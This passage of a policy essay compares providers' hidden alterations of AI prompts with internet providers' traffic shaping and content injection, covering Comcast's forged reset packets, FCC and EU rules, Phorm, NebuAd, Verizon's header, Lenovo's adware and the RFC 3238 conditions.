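Clark and colleagues come closer to a political claim. They doubt that any design can be neutral between competing interests, and they consider the objection that favouring users over providers is itself a bias. They defend favouring users mainly by arguing that users' choices drive competition. This kind of competition requires information, since customers who do not know that a provider alters their prompts cannot leave over it.

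### When the user may be the danger

In the file transfer, the sender and the recipient both want the file to arrive intact. But AI safety measures exist partly because some users want help with things that a provider has good reason to prevent. In those cases, the safeguard is supposed to stop the user from getting that help.

Saltzer and colleagues, who developed the end-to-end argument, accepted that a network might automatically encrypt all its traffic to stop a misbehaving user from deliberately sending out secrets, even though applications would still need their own encryption. In their later paper, Clark and Blumenthal treat protecting people from bad actors as part of the trust-to-trust approach. A provider can therefore act against a dangerous request without violating any sensible version of the principle, and the advice to leave changes to the user does not work for such requests.

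Even if the provider should act, it does not follow that it should alter the request. A postal worker who suspects that a parcel contains a bomb should stop the parcel, not replace the contents with something harmless and deliver it in the sender's name.

An interpreter is a harder case, because changing the words is the interpreter's job. Suppose a speaker at a tense negotiation says, "Your offer is an insult," and the interpreter turns this into "We had hoped for more." The softer version may stop the other side from walking out. But when they answer politely, the speaker will think they have accepted the rebuke and may plan the next demand on that basis. The interpreter could instead say, "I have left out a remark that I would prefer not to repeat." This also withholds the insult, but both sides know something is missing. Similarly, a provider can tell a user that it has restricted a request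 without revealing the exact rule or supplying the dangerous information.

There may still be a reason for secrecy if even a brief notice would help an attacker. Floyd and Daigle recognised that attackers could use notices from virus scanners to improve their viruses until they passed the scan, but expected attackers to do this with any scanner. Floyd and Daigle accepted this drawback so that the publishers of harmless content could protect themselves. Their judgement may not apply to AI, where an attacker who gets a vague answer may not realise that there is a safeguard to get around.

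The problem of safeguards catching harmless people by mistake does carry over. The provider usually cannot tell the parent from the poisoner, so it treats them the same way. If it openly declines to give amounts, the parent can explain the situation or check the product's safety information, but if it alters the question without telling anyone, the parent may not realise there is more to find out.

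### Chat applications and programming interfaces

The comparison with a carrier is weakest for a consumer chat application. The provider wrote the application and its standing instructions, and users expect a finished product to have its own style and limits. They also read each reply and can object if it doesn't address what they asked, just as a listener on the phone can ask the speaker to repeat a word.

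Software that uses the API is often more like the recorded message. It may send thousands of requests overnight and pass the replies to another program before anyone reads them. A hospital's software, for example, might send a model the label of each cleaning product and ask for the maximum safe concentration, or a blank if the label gives none. Suppose the provider's classifier flags some of these requests, and the provider appends "Please leave out any amounts." The model would return blanks, and the software would record that those products have no stated limit. The parent in the chat application got an unhelpful answer, but the hospital would have a false safety record. A developer who investigated would find nothing wrong with the request their software sent.

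A person who reads every reply may also be unable to identify the cause of a bad one. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, raised this problem on June 9, after reading that Fable 5 would have safeguards invisible to users. Ready had trained a model to rank results for a small travel application and worried that this might count as the AI development that Anthropic was restricting. If Claude gave bad advice, Ready would not know whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was impossible or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic soon apologised, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

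These cases show why developers need to know about alterations, but they do not show that the provider is a carrier. A developer sends requests to a particular company's model and accepts that company's terms. According to the announcement that Ready quotes, using Claude to develop competing models already violated Anthropic's terms of service. A provider that rejects such requests is enforcing its terms, as any supplier might. A developer whose request is openly rejected can change it or use another supplier.

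The carrier comparison is strongest when a company runs a model that somebody else made. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so a company can run them on its own computers and charge developers for access. A developer who uses this service has chosen the model and is paying the company to run it. If the company adds a sentence to the developer's request, it acts much like the hotel that redirects a guest's email. The company may be trying to help, but the developer wanted that model's answer to the text they sent.

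## Traffic shaping by internet providers and the duty to disclose it

Regulators have argued for almost twenty years over what internet providers may do to customers' traffic and what they must disclose to them. The best-known dispute began in 2007, when subscribers to Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, found that they could not share files. Comcast was practising traffic shaping, which means slowing, delaying or blocking some traffic while letting other traffic through. Many providers shaped traffic, but Comcast did it by sending packets that appeared to come from its customers and the people they were connected to.

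### How Comcast ended connections

BitTorrent lets many computers share a large file by downloading pieces of it from one another. Its connections used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a standard that puts packets in order and resends any that go missing. TCP also lets a computer break off a connection when something has gone wrong, by sending a reset packet. The receiving computer checks that the reset carries the other computer's address and a number that fits the current point in the exchange, but it cannot verify who sent the packet.

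Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007) investigated Comcast for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and explained the method with a hypothetical example. Alice, a Comcast customer, has a complete copy of a file, and Bob connects from another network to download it.

1. Comcast's equipment detects that the connection is using BitTorrent.
2. The equipment sends Bob's computer several reset packets that carry Alice's address, and sends Alice's computer several that carry Bob's.
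3. Each computer treats the resets as genuine and closes its side of the connection.
4. Bob may see a message that the remote computer closed the connection.

In *Comcast Blocks Some Internet Traffic* (2007), Associated Press reporter Peter Svensson compared Comcast's blocking to a telephone operator who breaks into a call and tells each speaker, in the other's voice, "Sorry, I have to hang up."

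### How customers found out

In early 2007, Robb Topolski, a Comcast subscriber in Oregon who had tested software for Intel, noticed that his uploads of rare recordings from the Tin Pan Alley era were failing. He ran a packet sniffer, which records the packets a computer sends and receives, and found resets he could not explain. He suspected Comcast, but he could see only his own end of the connection.

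The AP then ran its own tests around the country. Fox News' *Comcast Blocks Bible From Being Uploaded* describes one in which a reporter tried to download the King James Bible from two computers with Comcast connections. Two of the three attempts failed, and the third started only after ten minutes.

EFF's tests came closest to proof because the investigators recorded the traffic at both ends. One computer received resets bearing the other's address, but the recording at the other end showed that no resets had been sent. Somebody in between must have forged them. To identify the source, Eckersley and colleagues compared Comcast connections in California and Oregon with connections from other providers. In more than a dozen tests, they saw this interference only on incoming connections to Comcast subscribers.

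Comcast's account changed. In August 2007 a spokesman denied that the company blocked any application or throttled any traffic. In October, according to a New York Times report quoted in CITP Blog's *Comcast and Net Neutrality*, an executive said Comcast was only postponing some transfers, and compared the effect to a busy signal. He would not discuss the technology in detail because spammers and other "miscreants" might exploit the information.

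Comcast later told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it sent resets only when the network was congested, which was also untrue. Topolski had found that about 40% of his BitTorrent upload connections were reset regardless of the time of day. EFF had triggered resets with a 500-kilobyte file, about the size of a photograph, on a connection that had been idle for a day. In July 2008 Comcast admitted that its system sent resets regardless of congestion.

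The system also seems to have disrupted software unrelated to file-sharing. Eckersley and colleagues considered it credible that forged resets had interfered with Lotus Notes, which many businesses used for email and calendars. The problem reportedly stopped after people discussed it publicly. As Topolski told Svensson, customers had no way to report a fault in a system that Comcast did not admit to running.

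### What the FCC decided

In 2005 the FCC published a policy statement that entitled consumers to run the applications of their choice, subject to "reasonable network management". PBS (2008) noted that the agency had never explicitly defined this phrase. In August 2008 the FCC decided by three votes to two, in *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (2008), that Comcast's practice was not reasonable network management.

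The majority reasoned that a provider might single out particular applications to hurt its competitors. Comcast sold video on demand, and people could use BitTorrent to watch video instead. The FCC therefore required Comcast to show that its practice was carefully tailored to serve a critically important interest. The commissioners assumed that easing congestion was important enough, and asked whether the resets were a good way to do it.

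They found that the resets affected too many people. A customer who used very little capacity could lose a connection for using BitTorrent, even in the middle of the night. The equipment also seemed to cover areas much larger than a congested neighbourhood, since Topolski's packets had passed four routers before the resets interrupted them. The practice also missed people who were causing congestion, because someone using a different program could download enormous files at the busiest hour without interference. Comcast could instead have slowed the heaviest users or charged them more, whatever software they ran.

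The FCC also criticised Comcast for keeping the practice secret, since customers whose BitTorrent transfers failed would probably blame BitTorrent. Comcast replied that its terms of use had always mentioned "speed and upstream and downstream rate limitations". The commissioners thought this wording was useless to an ordinary customer, because every connection has a speed limit and nobody could have worked out from it that Comcast was targeting file-sharing. They added that a hallmark of a reasonable practice is that the provider is willing to tell its customers about it.

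That test works well for Comcast, which misled people even after they had evidence, but it is less reliable as a general rule. A company that filters spam, for example, may have good reasons not to publish exactly how its filter works. CircleID's *No Fines for Comcast*, which defended the company, conceded that the early lack of disclosure was questionable but doubted that any carrier could explain its network management to a typical consumer. Explaining every detail would be hard, but a typical consumer could easily understand "we interrupt BitTorrent uploads."

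The FCC gave Comcast 30 days to disclose what equipment it had used, when and where, and to submit a plan for ending the practice by the end of 2008. Comcast also had to tell the public how it would manage traffic afterwards, including the thresholds that would trigger any limits. The FCC did not impose a fine, and Comcast pointed out that it had already set itself the year-end deadline.

Multichannel News' *FCC Hammers Comcast* reported that Commissioner Robert McDowell, who voted against the order, called the evidence "thin and conflicting". That may have been fair about some details, but Comcast had by then admitted to sending the resets at all hours, so the main facts were not in doubt.

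### Why forged resets resemble appended instructions

Most traffic shaping has little in common with changing a prompt. If a provider slows a video, the viewer waits longer for the same video. A forged reset packet is much closer to an instruction appended to a prompt, because in both cases a company adds its own message and attributes it to somebody else.

In the bathroom example, the provider asked the model to leave out amounts, and the model treated the request as the parent's. In the same way, Bob's computer treated Comcast's reset as Alice's. Both the AI provider and Comcast could have acted in their own names. Eckersley and colleagues thought Comcast would have behaved less badly if it had dropped some packets during congestion, or even blocked certain kinds of connection outright.

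They also answered the objection that Comcast had deceived only computers. Bob is deceived too, because he reads that the remote computer closed the connection when in fact somebody blocked it. He may waste hours checking Alice's settings or his own. Martin (2008), in *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*, compared Comcast to a post office that chooses not to deliver a letter and hides this by returning it stamped "address unknown".

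An appended instruction would be harder to notice than a forged reset, because Bob at least knows that his download failed, while the parent gets a reply that looks complete. The parent also couldn't repeat EFF's test, because it depended on recording the traffic at both ends. Even with access to both ends, outsiders needed months to confirm what Comcast was doing.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because Comcast only carried traffic between Alice and Bob, while an AI provider is partly the recipient of a prompt.

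### How the duty to disclose outlasted the bans

Comcast challenged the FCC's order, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it in 2010. According to the Benton Institute's *Comcast Throttles Peer-to-Peer Traffic*, the court found that the FCC had no "statutorily mandated responsibility" to enforce network neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic equally. The court ruled only that the FCC lacked the power to stop Comcast from forging packets, not that forging them was acceptable.

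Since then, the dispute has mostly been about how the law classifies internet access. If access is a "telecommunications service", like telephone calls, the FCC can regulate providers as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. If it is an "information service", the FCC's powers are much weaker. The table shows how the federal rules changed.

| Date | Event | Bans on blocking and throttling | Duty to disclose |
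|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | The FCC adopts its first binding rules | Yes, though weaker for mobile networks | Yes |
| January 2014 | In *Verizon v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit strikes down the bans | No | Yes |
| 2015 | The FCC classifies access as a telecommunications service | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| December 2017 | The FCC reverses the classification, with effect from June 2018 | No | Yes |
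| April 2024 | The FCC restores the 2015 classification | Adopted, but never in force | Yes |
| January 2025 | The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sets aside the 2024 order | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | The FCC simplifies the labels that providers must show to customers | No | Yes |

The bans have been in force for only about five years in total, from late 2011 to early 2014 and from mid-2015 to mid-2018. The requirement that providers disclose their practices has applied continuously since late 2011.

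The disclosure requirement survived partly because it did not depend on how the FCC classified providers. In *Verizon*, the court found that the bans treated providers as common carriers although the FCC had not classified them as such, but it let the disclosure rule stand. The FCC based the later version of that rule on parts of the Communications Act unrelated to common carriers, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this in 2019. In 2021, Congress also ordered the FCC to require providers to display labels describing their plans.

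Disclosure also appealed to people who opposed the bans. They argued that if providers had to publish what they did, customers could leave and consumer-protection authorities could act against false statements. When the FCC repealed the bans in 2017, it kept the disclosure rule for this reason.

The Sixth Circuit's decision may have settled how internet access is classified. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and under that doctrine the D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and its reversal. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025), the Sixth Circuit then looked for the best reading of the law and decided that internet access is an information service. The decision left states free to act, and California and Washington have their own neutrality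 rules for every provider operating there. In Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025), law professor Daniel Lyons predicted that net neutrality supporters would keep working at the state level.

In August 2025, the FCC's notice *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) removed the 2024 rules from the federal code. The restored rule requires providers to publish accurate information about their network management practices, performance and commercial terms, on a public website or through the FCC. It also defines a practice as reasonable if it is "appropriate and tailored to achieving a legitimate network management purpose". The 2024 definition was narrower, because it required a mainly technical justification and excluded "other business practices". The difference now has little effect at the federal level, because providers no longer need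 to justify a practice as reasonable network management. The FCC's rules would let a provider block BitTorrent, for example, as long as it disclosed this.

The duty remains in late 2026, but the FCC has made the labels easier to overlook. *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026), an order from July, still requires each label to link to the provider's network management practices, but it lets providers show a link instead of the label itself. A customer may therefore have to follow two links to find out whether the company slows any traffic. The FCC acknowledged that fewer people may read the labels as a result. Salespeople on the phone must summarise prices and speeds but need not mention network management. Providers will also no longer need to publish the labels as data files or keep old ones for two years, which will make it harder for outsiders to compare companies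 or check what a company used to promise. Most of these changes were to take effect only after a further government review.

The rule requires only general disclosure, not a notice each time a provider intervenes.

### The European test

The European Union still requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally under Article 3(3) of Regulation 2015/2120, but allows reasonable traffic management. To count as reasonable, a measure must be transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate. It must be based on technical differences between kinds of traffic rather than commercial considerations, must not monitor specific content and must last no longer than necessary.

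Providers may not go further by blocking, slowing, altering, restricting or degrading particular content or applications unless this is necessary for one of three purposes:

- to comply with the law
- to protect the security and integrity of the network, the services that run on it or users' equipment
- to prevent imminent congestion or relieve exceptional or temporary congestion, provided that they treat equivalent kinds of traffic alike

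According to the regulation's introductory text, altering means changing the content of a communication, so internet providers may compress data to save capacity if the content stays the same. Under the same definition, an AI provider alters a prompt by rewriting it but not by splitting it into tokens.

Comcast's resets would have failed this test because they singled out certain applications, ran when there was no congestion and were secret. Telling customers would not have been enough, because transparency is only one of several conditions in the EU. But under the FCC's current rules, disclosure is a provider's main duty to its customers. If passed, the European Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act would overhaul EU telecoms law and could change the wording or place of Article 3(3).

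### What carries over to AI

Both the FCC's 2008 test and the EU's begin with the provider's purpose, a starting point that is just as useful for AI. Comcast had a commercial reason to interfere with a rival source of video. An AI provider that withholds the amounts of a poison gains little except safety and a better reputation. If the same provider secretly limits help with building AI models, it may have a sincere safety reason, but it also sells AI models, so the restriction needs closer scrutiny, which secrecy makes harder.

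The FCC's questions about tailoring also apply to the bathroom example. The added sentence affects too many people, since nearly everyone who asks about mixing cleaning products wants to avoid an accident. It may also miss the rare poisoner, who can ask about each chemical separately. The provider could instead openly decline to give amounts. To justify the hidden sentence, the provider would have to show that secrecy prevents harm that an open refusal would not.

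Applying the full test to every safeguard would be too strict. The FCC used it because Comcast had singled out particular applications, but an AI safeguard has to single out dangerous requests to work. For the same reason, AI providers could not follow the EU's rule against monitoring specific content. The EU's three exceptions don't fit well either, because many dangerous questions are legal to ask and do no damage to the provider's computers. A similar rule for AI would need an exception for preventing harm to other people.

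The FCC's objection to vague terms applies directly to AI providers' notices. The parent would learn about as little from "Safety systems may affect some responses" as Comcast's customers learned from "rate limitations." A useful notice would identify the kinds of request affected and what the provider does to them, even if the provider kept the exact triggers secret.

AI users generally have more choice of provider than Comcast's customers did. Eckersley and colleagues noted that Comcast was the only home internet provider available to many Americans, or one of two. People who dislike one AI company's restrictions can usually try another's model or run a freely available one. This choice weakens the case for banning alterations, but not the case for disclosing them. When Comcast's supporters argued in 2008 that competition would keep providers honest, the FCC replied that they had ignored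 how little customers knew about what providers were doing.

AI providers also have a stake in what their models write, whereas Comcast had no comparable interest in the files its customers shared. The FCC rejected the argument that its order would violate internet companies' freedom of speech, partly because nobody would think that a file sent over BitTorrent expressed Comcast's views. People do hold an AI company responsible for its model's replies, so the company can reasonably refuse to have its model explain how to poison someone.

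Neutrality is the hardest part of internet traffic rules to carry over to AI providers. A network can deliver a file unchanged, and everyone can agree on what that means. A model's reply has no unshaped version to compare it with, because the provider chose the training that produced it, so a rule requiring neutral replies would be impossible to apply. But the user's input has a neutral version, which is the text the user sent. A regulator could require providers to deliver that text to the model unchanged, or to disclose any change, without deciding what a neutral answer would be.

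## Content injection by internet providers and the rules on consent

Content injection means adding to or changing the content of a communication in transit. A web page, like a prompt, has an original version, so anyone who compares the page its publisher sent with the page a reader received can detect injection. Internet providers have injected advertising, tracking codes and security warnings, and the resulting disputes were largely about what counts as a customer's consent.

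### How often pages arrived changed

In July 2007, researchers put up a web page that could detect changes to itself. Reis, Gribble and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*, describe how the check worked:

1. A visitor's browser downloaded a small starting page, which contained a program and an encoded copy of the full test page.
2. The program requested the full test page in the ordinary way. Software that altered web pages would alter this one too, because the request looked like any other.
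3. The program compared the page that arrived with the encoded copy.
4. If the two differed, the program reported the difference to the researchers and showed the visitor a message.

The method resembles the checksum in a careful file transfer, except that a full copy also reveals what has changed.

Most visitors came from two technology news sites, Slashdot and Digg. Over 20 days the researchers collected results from 50,171 internet addresses. At 657 of these (1.3%), at least part of the page had changed. The true figure for these visitors may have been higher, since some software alters only certain pages and may have skipped this one. But technical people probably install more filtering software than most, so the figure may not hold for the general public.

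About 70% of the changes came from programs on visitors' own computers, mainly popup and ad blockers. Internet providers appeared to have changed the page deliberately at only 46 addresses, fewer than one in a thousand. Some compressed pages to save capacity, and others inserted advertising. Malicious software altered the page at three addresses.

Several of the helpful programs did more damage than the advertising. At 125 IP addresses, the filtering software opened a security hole in the test page. The ad blocker Ad Muncher, for example, copied each page's web address into the page, inside a comment that browsers ignore. An attacker could write a link whose address ended the comment early and continued with code, which the browser would run as if it came from the website. Reis and colleagues used this flaw to take over a replica of a bank's home page, so that its login form would send the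 customer's password to the attacker. The flaw affected nearly every unencrypted site that an Ad Muncher user visited. The developer fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

A popup blocker in CA Personal Firewall, a security program, inserted its code into the boxes where people typed comments on websites, and the code then appeared in the comments they posted. The researchers found 28 examples on the social network MySpace alone. Other readers would have had no reason to think anyone but the commenter had put it there.

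Some visitors who knew about a change blamed their internet provider when their own firewall was responsible.

### Advertising and tracking

The table compares four commercial disputes with a system that Comcast built to warn customers about infected computers.

| Case | What the company changed | Whom it told | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phorm and BT, United Kingdom, from 2006 | Customers' web browsing, to place tracking cookies | Nobody, in the first two trials | BT dropped the system, and the UK tightened its law |
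| NebuAd and several US internet providers, 2007–2008 | Web pages, by adding hidden code | Embarq's customers, in its privacy policy | NebuAd shut down |
| Verizon, from 2012 | Customers' outgoing requests, by adding an identifier | Nobody for almost two years | A $1.35 million fine and new consent rules |
| Lenovo, from 2014 | Web pages, by adding pop-up advertisements | Buyers, in a pop-up window after they had started using the laptop | A settlement with the FTC and 32 states |
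| Comcast's infection warnings, by 2011 | Web pages, by adding a warning | The customer, each time | The design became a historical document in 2021 |

In 2006 and 2007, the advertising company Phorm and BT, Britain's largest internet provider, tested a system on thousands of BT customers without telling them. The system tracked the sites people visited to choose advertisements for them. It used cookies, small pieces of text that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. The blog Circle of 13 (2008) reported that British technologists thought such a system might amount to illegal wiretapping.

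British prosecutors decided in 2011 not to bring charges. The European Commission had meanwhile started legal action against the UK for failing to protect people's communications. British law at the time let a company intercept messages if it had reasonable grounds to believe that people had consented. The UK removed that defence, so a company's belief that its customers have agreed is no longer enough, and the Commission closed its case in 2012.

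#### NebuAd and *Kirch v. Embarq*

NebuAd offered American internet providers a similar system. Robb Topolski, who had earlier exposed Comcast's forged packets, tested it on the network of WOW!, an internet provider, for the advocacy groups Free Press and Public Knowledge. According to Free Press (2008), he found that NebuAd added hidden code to web pages. The code sent the browser to a site the customer had not asked for, which installed more code and tracking cookies. Apparently neither the customers nor the websites knew.

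According to Next TV's *NebuAd Responds To Critical Report*, NebuAd replied that it did not modify any publisher's code. But Reis and colleagues had independently found code from NebuAd's servers in their test page at five addresses. NebuAd may have meant that it only added to the publisher's code and left the original intact. An AI provider that appends an instruction to a prompt could likewise say that it did not modify the user's words, which would be just as misleading.

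In the best-documented trial, the internet provider Embarq ran its customers' traffic in Gardner, Kansas, through a NebuAd device from December 2007 to March 2008. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas recorded in *Kirch et al v. Embarq Management Co. et al* (2011) that the trial covered about 26,000 subscribers and that NebuAd paid Embarq $29,143, or roughly $1.12 per subscriber.

Before the trial, Embarq added a paragraph to its privacy policy saying that it might use the websites customers visited to target advertisements, with a link to opt out. Customers who opted out would get no targeted advertisements, and NebuAd would not build profiles of them, but their traffic would still pass through its device.

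Kathleen Kirch, one of the customers who sued, did not remember reading the policy and testified that she usually just clicked "I agree". The court held that she had consented anyway, because she had accepted terms that Embarq could change by posting new ones on its website, and had kept using the service. It dismissed her objection to the opt-out because she had never tried to use it.

In *Kirch v. Embarq Management Co.* (2012), the Tenth Circuit upheld the ruling for Embarq without deciding whether customers had consented. It found that Embarq had seen no more of its customers' traffic than any internet provider does in the ordinary course of business. If anyone had intercepted messages, it was NebuAd, and the wiretapping law did not let customers sue Embarq for helping.

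Neither court decided whether an internet provider may change a web page. The Kirches had dropped their claims of trespass and unauthorised access to their computers, leaving only the wiretapping claim, which was about reading messages. Venkat reports in *Deep Packet Inspection (NebuAd) Litigation* that a judge in a similar Montana case dismissed the wiretapping claim but let a claim under the federal computer-access law continue. NebuAd later agreed to a $2.4 million settlement. Balasubramani (2011) noted in *Deep Packet Inspection Lawsuits* that the money would go to lawyers and public interest organisations, and none to the customers.

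The district court's idea of consent is a poor model for AI providers because consent to vague terms means little. A careful reader of Embarq's policy would have learned about targeted advertising, but not that another company's device would handle all their traffic even if they opted out.

#### Verizon's header

Verizon's case is closer to an altered prompt because the company changed what its customers sent. When a customer's phone requested an unencrypted web page, Verizon's network added a header (a line of information that travels with the request) containing a code unique to that customer. Websites received the header as part of the customer's request, and customers could not delete it because Verizon added it after the request had left the phone.

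Verizon began adding the code in December 2012, disclosed it in October 2014 and let customers opt out in March 2015, as *Verizon to pay $1.4M in 'supercookie' FCC settlement* (2016) reports. In January 2015, the researcher Jonathan Mayer showed that Turn, an advertising network, was using the code to restore tracking cookies that people had deleted. According to EFF, Verizon had claimed this was impossible, and Turn was one of its own advertising partners. An alteration can therefore cause harm that the company did not intend if others can read what it added.

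The FCC settled with Verizon in March 2016 under the open internet rules then in force. Verizon paid a $1.35 million fine and had to get customers' agreement before sharing the code with other companies, but it could choose to offer only an opt-out for tracking within Verizon. Data Protection Report's *Verizon settles FCC privacy investigation over use of supercookies* (2016) adds that Verizon had to send the FCC annual compliance reports for three years.

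The consent Verizon needed thus depended on who would receive the code. EFF's more basic objection was that an internet provider should modify customers' traffic only to deliver it. The settlement still allowed Verizon to modify traffic for other purposes if it followed the rules on consent.

#### Lenovo's laptops

In 2014, Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with an advertising program called VisualDiscovery preinstalled. When a user's cursor passed over a product on a website, the program showed pop-up advertisements for similar products. It did this even on encrypted websites, by placing itself between the browser and the site.

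Encrypted websites use digital certificates to prove their identity to a browser. VisualDiscovery replaced these with its own certificates without properly checking that the originals were valid. It also used the same easily cracked password on every laptop. The FTC (2017), the US consumer-protection agency, explained when it announced the settlement that an attacker who cracked the password could have intercepted users' communications with any website, including their bank's.

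Under the final order, Lenovo must get a customer's affirmative consent before preinstalled software of this kind runs, according to the FTC. It must also maintain a security programme for 20 years, with outside audits. The consent requirement is stricter than the one in Kansas, where continuing to use the service was enough. But Lenovo settled, so no court tested whether the law required affirmative consent.

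The two commissioners disagreed about whether Lenovo had deceived customers just by failing to mention the advertisements. Terrell McSweeny thought it had, and pointed out in a statement published by WRAL TechWire that the program also cut download speeds by almost a quarter. According to Mondaq's *Lenovo settlement occasions interesting debate*, Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting chairman, thought customers would expect advertising software to show advertisements. Her argument is stronger for a program that people know they have than for one that somebody else installed.

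### Comcast's warnings about infected computers

Comcast altered web pages for a much better reason: to warn customers whose traffic suggested that malicious software had infected their computers. *Comcast's Web Notification System Design* (Chung, Kasyanov and colleagues, 2011) describes how the company routed these customers' web requests through a proxy, a computer that fetches pages on a user's behalf. The proxy added code that displayed a message box on top of the page. The messages stopped once the customer acknowledged the warning.

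The engineers allowed Comcast to use the system only for critical warnings, and never to insert or replace advertising. Comcast could not keep copies of the pages, and it needed a way to exempt any website that the warnings might break. The company also ruled out reset packets after the criticism of its earlier practices.

Chung and colleagues anticipated the objection that an internet provider should never modify content, however good its motives. They replied that other companies already did so, often with equipment that inspected far more of their customers' traffic, and that Comcast was publishing how its system worked. Pointing to what other companies did is a weak defence. Their argument that customers needed the warnings is better, because people with infected computers may be losing passwords and money without knowing it. Comcast could have phoned or written to them without altering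 any content, but a warning on the screen would usually reach them sooner.

They also considered restricting an infected customer's connection until the customer dealt with the problem. That would have left web pages intact, but it could have been more disruptive than changing them, because it might have cut off an internet phone call or an online game without explanation.

An unexpected virus warning also looks like a common scam. The engineers therefore advised against asking for passwords in the message, and they wanted Comcast to keep a record of each warning so that customers could phone to check that it was real without relying on anything in the message.

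The engineers' requirements did not include permission from the customer or the website, so formal consent was weaker than in Embarq's trial. The system was still much easier to defend because customers could see the warning, whereas AI users never see an instruction appended to their input.

### The engineers' conditions

When engineers proposed standard services for changing content inside the network, one of their colleagues called the idea "deeply evil". In the document known as RFC 3238, Floyd and Daigle took a more moderate position and recommended conditions that any such standard should meet. Three of them bear directly on altered prompts:

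- **Authorisation:** Either the reader or the publisher must explicitly authorise the service.
- **Detection:** The system should help both of them find out what the service has done, so that they can respond if it goes wrong.
- **Access to the original:** If the publisher still offers an unmodified version, the service must not stop readers from getting it.

Floyd and Daigle did not think authorisation was enough by itself. Someone who runs a translation program on their own computer can see the text before and after. If the network translates the text, they may be able to do little more than turn the service on or off. A publisher has a similar problem if it authorises a service to add local weather reports to its pages, because it may never see what readers receive. Readers who know about the change can at least discard the page.

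Floyd and Daigle rejected the possible reply that the publisher and the service it authorises form a single system, which can handle its own faults. They argued that calling the two one system does not help the publisher see what the service is doing. This objection is weaker against an AI provider, which usually runs both the model and the software that alters prompts, and can inspect both. But the provider can still miss a harmful change if it does not know the user's purpose.

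The working group that developed the standard responded in 2004 with *OPES Treatment of IAB Considerations* (Babir and Rousskov, 2004), which noted that the group could address a recommendation without adopting the technology its wording implied. The group's design relied mainly on a trace, which is information in a message identifying the services that handled it, and on a way for users to ask that a message bypass those services. The conditions applied only to systems built to this standard. NebuAd and Verizon had no obligation to follow them, and Comcast used a different protocol for its warnings.

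HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, has simpler tools for the same purpose. A publisher can mark a page "no-transform", which forbids proxies from changing its content. A user's browser can attach the same instruction to a request, but there it only asks proxies not to change the content. A proxy that modifies a successful response can report the change by replacing the usual status code, 200, with 203.

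These tools depend on the cooperation of the company making the change. The standard permits a proxy to use code 203 but does not require it. In the example that Chung and colleagues published, the page with Comcast's warning carries code 200, as if nobody had changed it. Most readers would not have noticed a 203 anyway, because browsers do not normally display the code for a page that loads. Proxies could also remove publishers' instructions. Reis and colleagues found that some had done so on their test page in order to store copies of it against the researchers' wishes.

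### How encryption ended most injection

Encryption solved much of the problem without the cooperation of internet providers. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, hides a page's content from the computers that carry it and lets the browser detect any change and reject the altered page.

In 2008, Reis and colleagues tested a copy of a bank's home page and found that it took about 840 milliseconds to start running in the browser with HTTPS and 240 without it. HTTPS also cut the number of visits their server could handle by more than 90%, while a tripwire cut it by only 4%. They therefore recommended tripwires to publishers who found HTTPS impractical, although a tripwire detects most changes but does not prevent them, and a determined attacker could disable it. Over the next decade, faster computers, free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted sites made HTTPS normal.

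NebuAd's system, Verizon's header and Comcast's warnings all depended on unencrypted traffic. As websites adopted HTTPS, internet providers could no longer make such changes, whether or not their customers had agreed to them. Encryption also stopped useful changes, such as compression for people with slow connections.

HTTPS protects a message only as it travels between two endpoints. It did not protect Lenovo's customers from VisualDiscovery, which ran on one of those endpoints, the laptop itself. An AI provider is also an endpoint, so HTTPS does not stop it from changing a prompt, and users need other kinds of checks.

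### The conditions applied to one appended sentence

Suppose a parent asks what not to mix with a bleach spray, and the provider appends "Please keep the answer general and leave out any amounts" to the question. In Floyd and Daigle's terms, the parent is the reader and the provider is the publisher.

The addition meets the authorisation condition on a literal reading, because the provider is one of the two endpoints and has authorised itself. But Floyd and Daigle were thinking of publishers changing their own pages. They said they knew of no proposed services that a publisher would authorise to change readers' requests, so they never considered whether the publisher's permission would be enough. The changes to requests they discussed were ones the user had authorised, such as removing identifying details for privacy.

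It makes more sense for the provider to ask the person whose message it is changing for permission. But if the change is a safeguard, a user who wants to poison someone would refuse it. The provider can avoid this problem by putting the restriction in the system prompt, since it does not need the user's permission to limit what its model will explain.

The hidden sentence fails the detection condition, because only the provider can see what it added. A tripwire would not help, because the parent's browser never receives the text that the model read. The provider could meet the condition by adding a line under the reply, such as "We asked the model to leave out amounts."

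Floyd and Daigle left publishers free to decide what to supply, and wrote that a publisher could even toss a coin to choose which version of a page to send. The provider might cite this in its defense. It supports the provider's right to give a general answer, but not to add words to the question, because the publisher in their example changes only its own page.

Access to the original is the hardest condition to apply. Floyd and Daigle required access only to versions that the publisher was still willing to offer, so a provider that will not give the amounts to anyone can meet the condition without revealing them. If the condition meant that the parent could always have the unaltered question answered, anyone could get around the safeguard by asking for the original.

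## Whether altering prompts makes AI systems safer

Altering prompts can make an AI system safer, but the benefits vary widely between models and uses, and safeguards that don't change the prompt have often done better in tests. Providers alter inputs for protection in four main ways: they add safety reminders around requests, mark documents so that the model treats them as data, redact personal details, and rewrite image prompts. Each method has drawbacks even when the user knows about it.

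### Safety reminders

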